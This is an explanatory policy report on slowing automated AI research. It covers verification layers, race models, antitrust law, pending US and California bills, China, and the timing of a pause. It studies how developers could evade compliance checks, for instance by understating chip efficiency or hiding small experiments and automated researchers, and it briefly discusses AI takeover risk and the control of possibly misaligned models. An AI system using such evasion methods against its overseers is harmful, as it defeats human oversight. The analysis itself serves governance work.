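For chips in known data centres, inspectors have to work out what kind of computation is running, which is called workload classification. Baker and colleagues describe six ways of gathering evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

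| Layer | How it would work | Readiness as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they run | Some versions are common, but secure ones pose unsolved problems and may require replacing chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the devices and the analysis need development |
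| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and inspectors repeat parts of the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but needs better methods and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up, with uncertain effect |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Mostly ready, with uncertain effect |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

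The sensor method shows why the technical layers need more work. A data centre declares that it spent a month training a permitted model. Inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They then estimate how much electricity the whole job should have used and compare this with the meter readings.

An operator could defeat this check by understating how efficiently its chips run. If it claims to run a job at 30 percent of the chips' theoretical speed but can really run it at 45 percent, the work takes only two thirds of the declared time and leaves a third of the capacity for something else. Inspectors therefore need good estimates of how efficiently each kind of job can run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. They also need ways to detect code and data designed to pass the spot checks.

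Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the chip and sensor layers until research has progressed substantially. Scott Alexander estimated that developing the monitoring technology for Plan A would take a year or two. Replacing insecure chips could take longer. If two governments agreed tomorrow to slow down, they would have to rely at first on inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and spies. They could also agree to treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear agreements do, so that inspectors wouldn't have to prove what happened at a site they couldn't enter.

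Whistleblowers are less likely to expose a violation when few people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is 87 percent. If only ten know, it is less than 10 percent. Automation makes this problem worse, because a project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need only a few supervisors. Even 200 people may all stay silent if they are afraid for the same reason.

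### Why small experiments are easy to hide

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. This spares universities and small companies from inspection, but it also leaves out much of AI research. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, an experiment a thousandth that size would use 10^23 operations, or about 2,900 chip-days. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could finish one every three days while drawing about 1.4 megawatts, less than many large hospitals use.

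AI researchers are easy to hide as well. If one chip can run one AI researcher, a developer could use half of the 1,000 chips to run 500 AI researchers around the clock and still complete an experiment every six days on the other half. The chips running the AI researchers would be doing inference, the same kind of computation as serving customers, so a method that distinguishes training from inference would not catch them, even at a data centre that inspectors visited every day. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction further, because a model spends much of its training generating attempts, which is also inference.

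Research results are the hardest part to find. A better training method may be a few lines of code or an idea that a researcher remembers. A company could comply fully with a pause on large training runs, collect a year's worth of such ideas, and use them all when the pause ends. Inspectors would see nothing wrong until the new model turned out much more capable than they expected.

Whether this undermines a slowdown depends on how large useful experiments have to be, which is disputed. Inspectors can see experiments near the size of frontier models, but if small ones are enough, automation speeds up research the most and inspectors can't see it happening. Verification is therefore least reliable when a slowdown would matter most. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power that a given capability requires, which is a reason to negotiate while frontier training still needs very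 large clusters.

### Which slowdowns are easiest to check

The table gives a rough judgment of how well outsiders could check each kind of slowdown, first at a company that cooperates and then between states that don't trust each other.

| Slowdown | At a cooperating company | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on public releases | Easy | Easy |
| Pause on large training runs | Easy | Feasible with inspections, though hidden sites remain a risk |
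| Limit on research's share of compute | Feasible, with disputes over what counts as research | Difficult |
| Waiting period before a model may do research | Feasible if the rule limits access; difficult if it limits purpose | Very difficult |
| Capability limit | Difficult, because a company may hide what its models can do | Very difficult |
| Limit on the pace of progress | Difficult, and the evidence comes months late | Very difficult |

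Of the slowdowns that would restrict AI development, a pause on large training runs is the easiest to verify. It wouldn't restrict the automated research that continues between runs, so it would work best with a waiting period. Rival countries could verify each other's pauses, while each government enforced the waiting period at home, where it can punish companies for false records and place evaluators inside them.

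How easily outsiders can verify a waiting period depends heavily on how the rule is worded. If the rule bans using a new model for capability research, somebody has to judge the purpose of millions of requests. If the rule says that only a named safety team may run the model inside the company for 90 days, evaluators have to check a list of permissions and look for violations in the logs. If the model is already on sale, they also have to check that other staff aren't using it through customer accounts. The second rule would block some harmless work, but it would let a company show its rivals that it was complying.

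## Would competitors undo a slowdown, and could law or treaty bind them?

Even a slowdown that outsiders could verify perfectly would fail if developers gained more by breaking it than by keeping it. The leading American companies are only months apart, so one that slows down alone for long will probably fall behind. A law could bind all of them, but as of early December 2026 neither Congress nor California had passed one that limits automated AI research, and no treaty limited it either. The most relevant federal draft would take 18 months to apply in full.

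### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B are equally advanced, and each decides every month whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented payoffs for each developer in points per month, combining profit, position and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

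The two developers face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer slowing together to racing together, but each gets two points more by racing, whatever the other does. By racing, A gets 8 instead of 6 if B slows, and 3 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 3.

A penalty can change the result. If a developer that races can expect to lose more than two points a month to penalties, slowing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A regulator that catches 40 percent of violations would need a penalty above 5 points, while one that catches 80 percent would need a penalty above 2.5. Better inspection therefore allows a smaller penalty, but inspection with no penalty would not make slowing the better choice.

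Verification can still work without a regulator if the developers can punish each other. Suppose two developers agree to slow down for ten months, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. A developer that complies gets 60 points. One that cheats from the start and is caught after a month gets 8 points for that month and 3 for each of the other nine, or 35 in all. Cheating earns more points than complying only if it goes unnoticed for more than six months. A benchmark index takes about that long to show that a developer's pace has changed, so the index alone would be too slow to deter cheating.

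A fixed end date weakens an agreement. Even if checks take only a month, a developer can gain by cheating during roughly the last seven weeks, because its rival has too little time left to retaliate. Each developer can foresee this and may decide to cheat first. An agreement that renews automatically is less prone to this problem.

If A instead starts a year ahead, it can slow alone without losing first place, so its payoff for doing that might rise from 1 to 4. Racing while B slows adds little to a comfortable lead, so that payoff might fall from 8 to 5. A then does better by slowing, whatever B does. But B still races, and as it catches up, A's payoffs return to those in the table. A long lead therefore makes a slowdown possible only while it lasts. One of Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay likewise ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

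All of this assumes that a developer gains from getting ahead. If A thought that racing might well produce a model it couldn't contain, its payoff for racing while B slowed down might fall from 8 to 5. A would then want to slow down if it expected B to slow down, and to race only if it expected B to race. If B felt the same way, neither would have a reason to cheat, and reliable verification would be enough without penalties. How much law a slowdown needs therefore depends partly on how dangerous the developers think racing is.

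### What happens when developers can cut corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster equally bad for everyone.

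A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the n teams all settle on the same level of safety:

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

In the model, with two teams, a maximum skill of 1 and full enmity, half of all races end in disaster. With four teams, three quarters do. With two teams, halving the enmity removes the danger. Doubling the maximum skill also removes it, because winning then depends more on ability and less on who cuts the most corners.

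In the model, the race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's skill. The leading team then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. Under full enmity, its safety level equals its lead. A leader that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40 percent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90 percent risk. Two teams with random skills between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so average safety is one third, compared with one half when nobody knows who is ahead.

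The case for transparency depends on what is disclosed. Companies that learn from published capability scores that they are close to a rival might take more risks. Learning whether a rival is keeping a promise has the opposite effect, as in the ten-month agreement. Evaluators could partly separate the two kinds of information by confirming that a company is obeying a waiting period without revealing how good its newest model is.

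In the model, teams choose their safety level once and can't negotiate, watch each other or stop halfway. Only one team wins, and nobody finds a misaligned AI system in time to repair it. Safety always slows a team down, whereas in practice a reliable AI system may also sell better. These simplifications make the model more useful for showing what makes a race worse (more teams, more hostility, smaller leads) than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

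### How long the leads are

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* defended Anthropic's six-week delay as very substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If a few months means three, a leading company could probably stay ahead despite the two-month delay that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day waiting period. It could not stay ahead through the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

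Chinese developers are probably further behind than American competitors are. Epoch AI calculated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That gap is still short compared with the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are necessary.

Part of the American lead comes from hardware. In a paper about two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. It attributes this lead to American and allied innovation and to export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. These controls help preserve a lead that the United States could use for a slowdown, but they would help less if AI research can rely on small experiments.

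Investors add to the pressure against slowing down. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic went public in November and that its shares fell below their initial price of $83 in the week before Amodei announced the delay. The article treats the gap between the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of this pressure. But the shares rose on the day of the announcement, so investors don't react badly to every delay.

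Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and has told investors to expect an enormous market. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and concludes that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, however sincere its leaders are.

Rivals also have evidence that automated research produces better models. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large improvement in its Gemini models. A company has a marketing reason to describe its progress this way. But if the description is accurate, a competitor that waits before using each new model for research gives up a method that is speeding up its rivals' progress.

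### Whether good practices spread

Amodei believes that competition can also push companies towards safety. In his second essay, he writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

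In the two-developer example, this effect would raise the payoff for slowing down. Three extra points a month would make slowing the better choice even if the rival raced, but one would not be enough.

Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of one AI company following another's practice. Anthropic committed to them in early September, and OpenAI announced a pilot in November. Hiring may have had little to do with OpenAI's decision, since the company had also just been through the Hugging Face attack and the dispute over its dismissed researchers. OpenAI's version was much narrower, which suggests that companies copy the visible part of a practice more readily than the expensive part.

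Mowshowitz also questions the hiring evidence because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, which may give rivals an exaggerated impression of how much recruits care about safety. That impression could still be useful while it lasts. But a slowdown is a far bigger sacrifice than letting in a few evaluators, and some of the best researchers want to work wherever the newest models are, so racing might well help a company recruit.

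### What companies may agree among themselves

Competing AI developers might not need a new law if they could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering whether it did any good. Courts could see a joint promise to delay training or hold back releases as such a deal.

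A safety motive may not be a defence under US antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that break antitrust law can face criminal fines and have to pay injured parties three times their losses.

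A company can delay its own models whenever it likes, and competitors can generally still cooperate by publishing safety research, reporting incidents and lobbying together for legislation. Coordinating on the measures that would slow development most, such as a shared limit on its pace, is harder. In his September essay, Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

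Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". There is good reason for suspicion, because companies that may legally discuss when to release models could also use the discussions to keep prices up or to set standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. An exemption would be harder to abuse if it covered only specified safety limits, required officials to attend the meetings and expired after a year or two.

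Legislation would mostly avoid the problem, because companies wouldn't have to agree with each other on a limit set by law. It would also bind developers that didn't want to join an agreement.

### Bills in Congress and California

Amodei's outline for a federal law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or deploying it internally. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, that a qualified agency could extend substantially. The government could also block models, including ones in training or internal use, if they posed an unacceptable risk.

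This goes well beyond what Anthropic wanted in June, when Amodei proposed requiring tests for four kinds of risk and giving the government power to block deployment. One of the four risks was automated research that could accelerate the other three. Amodei did not propose a waiting period.

In between, Anthropic circulated a much weaker bill, and Politico published a leaked draft in October. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably made it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry", and the company promised to revise the bill. Legislators would therefore do well to judge Anthropic's position by the bill text it supports rather than by its chief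 executive's essays.

The table compares Amodei's outline with five bills.

| Proposal | Would it slow automated research? | Who would enforce it? | How soon could it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Yes, through the waiting period | A qualified agency, not yet named | Not yet a bill |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, if the regulator chose to limit capability growth | The Commerce Department | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures 18 months after passage |
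| MONITOR Act | Not much, because its licences cover releases | A new Commerce Department regulator, using independent verifiers | Only after Congress passes it and the regulator is running |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Not much, unless the government blocked a model | A new Commerce Department regulator, using independent verifiers | Only after Congress passes it and the regulator is running |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, by stopping advanced development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Only after Congress passes it; the department would take time to set up |
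| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | Yes, by capping the computing power used for it | The state's emergency services office | Probably 2028 |

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing frontier models. The center could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

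The law doesn't require officials to use these powers, so it might not slow AI development if they never did. Enforcing a limit on capability growth would also require the measurements that currently arrive months late. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power a company uses for research, would be easier to check.

The bill's delayed start is a bigger problem. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. At a constant speedup of 2, those 18 months would bring three years of progress at the former pace. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model much sooner, but Jacobs describes this power as one for "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Such an order would come after a warning, when much of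 the available time might already be gone.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A company that was refused a licence could keep using the model for its own research unless the regulator separately blocked that use. In September, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could require independent monitors at every company, not just willing ones.

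Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the other two Commerce Department bills, it would set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. The evaluations could produce better evidence of when automated research is speeding up, and officials might act on it. But nothing in the structure that Hashim and colleagues describe would slow research before officials acted.

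Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most restrictive bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI, because it also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. Greg Casar, who introduced the bill with Sanders, has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban would target the danger from automated research more directly, but it would have to specify how much human involvement makes self-improvement legal. If a single signature per model were enough, companies could comply without slowing down.

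### California's cap on research computing power

California may offer a more direct limit. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on December 7, state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker. It would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers may use for recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and the companies would file monthly safety reports for independent verification.

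The quarterly adjustment is important because a fixed percentage cap allows more computing as a company buys more chips. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, the office would have to lower a 10 percent cap to about 7 percent after one quarter and 5 percent after two to keep the permitted amount constant. The office would also have to decide which work counts as recursive self-improvement, and a company might relabel some of its research as product development.

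California laws usually take effect on the first of January after the governor signs them, so one passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. Lawmakers can make an urgent law effective immediately, but only by a two-thirds vote. A state also can't easily control research that a company moves to a data centre elsewhere. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters in California and would find it hard to leave the state altogether.

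California's bill would have little effect if Congress overrode it, which was a serious possibility for most of 2026. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September draft by Senate negotiators combined the same kind of override with a duty of care and a power to block models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three Commerce Department bills now overrides stronger state laws.

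Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Liability gives developers some reason to be careful, but it isn't enough on its own, because nobody could collect damages after an irreversible loss of control.

### Whether Congress will act

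Congress has been slow so far. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition asked for mandatory standards and for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally.

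The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats take control of both houses. The strongest draft already has a Republican supporter, but enactment will still require the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. The bills are evidence of what legislators are willing to consider, but they don't yet constrain any developer.

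A law also needs penalties large enough to deter companies from breaking it. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this point about Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Supervisors change how banks behave because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. A waiting period would need similar enforcement. If being first with a new model is worth billions of dollars, a company could skip the wait, pay a fine of a few million, and still profit. Losing permission to sell the model, or to train the next one, would be a stronger deterrent.

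*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) predicts that governments will eventually try to pace AI, probably after an alarming incident or when recursive self-improvement starts to frighten them. If nobody has worked out good enforcement mechanisms by then, Leicht expects governments to adopt flawed ones. This is a good reason to settle the definitions and build up the regulator now, even if the limits come later.

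### Whether a slowdown would help China

American law can't bind developers in China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that controlled the most capable AI might use it to entrench its power at home and threaten other countries. Leicht similarly argues that stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

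Automation makes this argument stronger. If American developers double their pace while Chinese developers stay at the former pace, the American lead grows each year by a year's worth of progress at the former pace. If a rule then held American companies to the former pace, their lead would stop growing but would not shrink. But if Chinese developers had also doubled their pace, the same rule would eliminate a seven-month lead in seven months.

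The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of better American models, a technique called distillation, and can steal algorithms or the models themselves. If the American frontier advances more slowly, they have less to copy. If this lowered the Chinese pace in the example from 2 to 1.5, the seven-month lead would last 14 months. The effect weakens as the gap closes.

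One of the most important unknowns is how much Chinese progress depends on copying American work. Better security would protect the American lead by reducing theft, but it would also make China's pace less dependent on America's. A country that wants to slow down should still prefer good security, because a stolen model would erase much of its lead at once.

Amodei argues that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it is ahead and has other ways to hold China back. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei supports including three sets of chip restrictions in the annual defence bill: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Tighter controls might allow more time for a domestic slowdown, but they might also convince China that any agreement was really meant to keep it behind, which would make a treaty harder to reach.

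Lifland would pause first and then negotiate. He thinks a pause would also show China that the United States was serious. He would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing, while trying to slow China down. China might use the pause to catch up. The United States could limit that risk by publishing an end date and extending the pause only if China took matching steps.

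All of these positions depend on whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. If it could, falling behind an authoritarian state could be a disaster, but if neither country knew how, arriving first would gain nothing. The argument about China is therefore strongest for people who think alignment is nearly solved and weakest for people who think it will take many years. This also explains how Amodei and Lifland can agree that the risk is serious but disagree about whether to pause.

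### Agreements between governments

Existing agreements cover information sharing and do not limit the pace of AI development. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could give each country earlier notice of a dangerous failure in the other. Its value depends on whether officials would report a failure that embarrassed them or revealed a secret project.

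According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The short deadline shows that an administration can move much faster than Congress. But auditors alone don't slow research, and a later administration could drop the policy.

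A coalition of democracies would be easier to assemble than a global agreement, and Amodei's plan puts it first. The Decoder called his June approach, which relied on alliances and export controls, "Cold War logic". An article from the Toda Peace Institute argues that governance of such serious risks must extend beyond one coalition. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks, and an international body that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have more legitimacy than a few rich countries, but the UN is unlikely to restrain the United States or China unless both have already agreed.

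The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have those two countries lead a coalition that halts the advance towards superintelligence while leaving existing AI in use. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth the size of the 10^26 run in the earlier examples, and monitor those above 10^22. They would also register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

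At the chip speed used earlier, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but need five years to reach the banned level. A developer could hide small experiments but could not easily hide a frontier model. Because algorithms keep improving, the draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The treaty would therefore stop most automated AI research, if inspectors could recognise it. The institute acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

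In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They argue that no great power would allow a rival to gain total dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival trying could spy on the project, sabotage its training runs, attack its data centres through computer networks and, as a last resort, bomb them. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from racing.

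In the two-developer game, sabotage would be a penalty that rivals impose without a regulator. It could work even between governments that would never sign an agreement, and fear of it might bring them to negotiate. But the threat has to be tied to something both sides can see. That is harder with automated AI research than with a nuclear launch, because a data centre that runs automated researchers looks like one that serves customers.

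A government might miss a rival's automated research, or attack a harmless project. Destroying chips would also leave the rival's best algorithms intact. The faster research goes, the less time a government has to confirm a threat before it acts. With two years' warning, it could check its intelligence and complain through diplomats first, but with ten weeks, it might have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and letting its rival continue.

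## When should a slowdown start, and what must the extra time achieve?

A government that has only ten weeks to check a warning would have done better to slow development earlier. But slowing early also has drawbacks, and people who favour a slowdown disagree about when it should start. Some would start before AI speeds up research much. Others would wait until it clearly has, or until models are almost capable enough to take over safety research.

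### Before research speeds up

The main reason to start early is that detection and lawmaking are both slow. A benchmark index takes about half a year to show that progress has doubled, and most of the SAFE AI Act would apply only 18 months after Congress passed it. To have such a law in force on the day progress doubles, Congress would need to pass it 18 months earlier, when the index would show nothing unusual. Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions are ready for it.

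Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would halt the advance towards superintelligence without waiting for research to accelerate. Stopping early also takes less foresight. A late halt works only if people know roughly where the danger begins, can still stop, and do so before they reach it. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* notes that a plan fails if any condition it depends on fails, and counts eight such conditions in Google's safety plan of April 2025. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 percent of the time. An early halt depends on fewer technical conditions, but it is much harder politically because governments would have to give up a great deal before seeing strong evidence of danger.

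Pausing too early can also make a later pause harder to achieve. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that people may decide the first pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when pausing would do more good.

At Anthropic, the onset has probably begun already. Starting early there can now only mean starting before the speedup grows much beyond 2.

### Once research speeds up

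The Institute for Progress would start a slowdown later. In August 2026, it proposed an if-then arrangement in which the US government would act only if research automation crossed a preset threshold. By then, there would be evidence of automation to observe, and the models would be good enough to help with safety work. Daniel Eth, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pacing to choosing not to attach a rocket engine that would take a car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

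The institute proposes 23 measures to prepare now, chosen to be cheap or useful even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what it does, and better defences against engineered viruses. The institute also wants a longer American lead, which would help only if it didn't come from speeding up automated research in the United States.

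The weakness of this approach is that some people may see the acceleration before others do. The institute notes that in August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup, while Anthropic's own results suggested that its newest models had started a steeper trend. A threshold based on Epoch's public figures would not have triggered a slowdown that month, even though Anthropic privately estimated that its speedup was already close to 2.

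### Saving the delay for later

If a company is six months ahead and pauses for six months while its models are still fairly harmless, it will have used up its lead before they become dangerous. A later pause also gives safety researchers better models, which can do more of the research and more closely resemble the dangerous systems.

When to start a slowdown depends on how long it can last. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political will they require. (These plans only partly match the AI Futures Project's plans with the same letters.) Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months and quickly hands work over to AI systems, even if the result is "janky". In Plan D,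 hardly anyone in charge is interested in safety, so a small team inside the company does what it can with limited compute.

If a slowdown can last ten years, it can start well before models are dangerous and still cover the dangerous period. A slowdown that can last only four months would waste most of that time by starting early. The time available depends on cooperation, so people who disagree about when to start partly disagree about how much cooperation to expect.

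*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues for stopping late under Plan C, at about the point where AI systems could take over safety research. It acknowledges that if methods for controlling possibly misaligned models stop working before then, continuing to that point probably carries a substantial risk of an AI takeover. A company could instead stop as soon as it might be unable to control a more capable model, but the roadmap argues that the total risk is probably lowest if the company accepts some danger earlier and saves more time for making the handover safe. It also argues that a large lead is a reason to slow down differently.

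### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

Bostrom provides the most explicit calculation. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. The patient could wait for a safer operation, but might die in the meantime. The calculation includes only the interests of people alive today.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which he models as a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42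 years.

The model then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile until another year of research would lower the risk by less than another year of ordinary deaths would cost. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year. It falls by 10 percentage points in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, so the best wait is about two and a half years. In general:

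best wait = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the value in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

The table shows some results from a fuller version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In this version, the future is worth 3 percent less for each year of delay, life after a successful launch is twice as good, and extra years count for less in an already long life.

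| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | 4 days | 4.4 years | 32 years |
| 10% | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

Long waits make sense only if the starting risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk, while very slow research may reduce it too little to justify waiting. A launch after a short wait can still be dangerous. If the starting risk is 20 percent and research reduces it by 10 percent a year, people would launch after 1.1 years with a 17.9 percent chance of killing everyone.

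Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, since researchers can then test the real system and use its help. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for the five years after that. A 20 percent risk would fall to 14 percent in the first few months and 10.5 percent a year later, but only to about 8 percent after another five years. Bostrom therefore suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In many versions of the model, the best policy even includes speeding up development before the pause.

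This advice depends heavily on the assumed schedule of safety progress, and nobody has measured the rates in it. Many of the best pauses in the model last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when the assumed rate drops.

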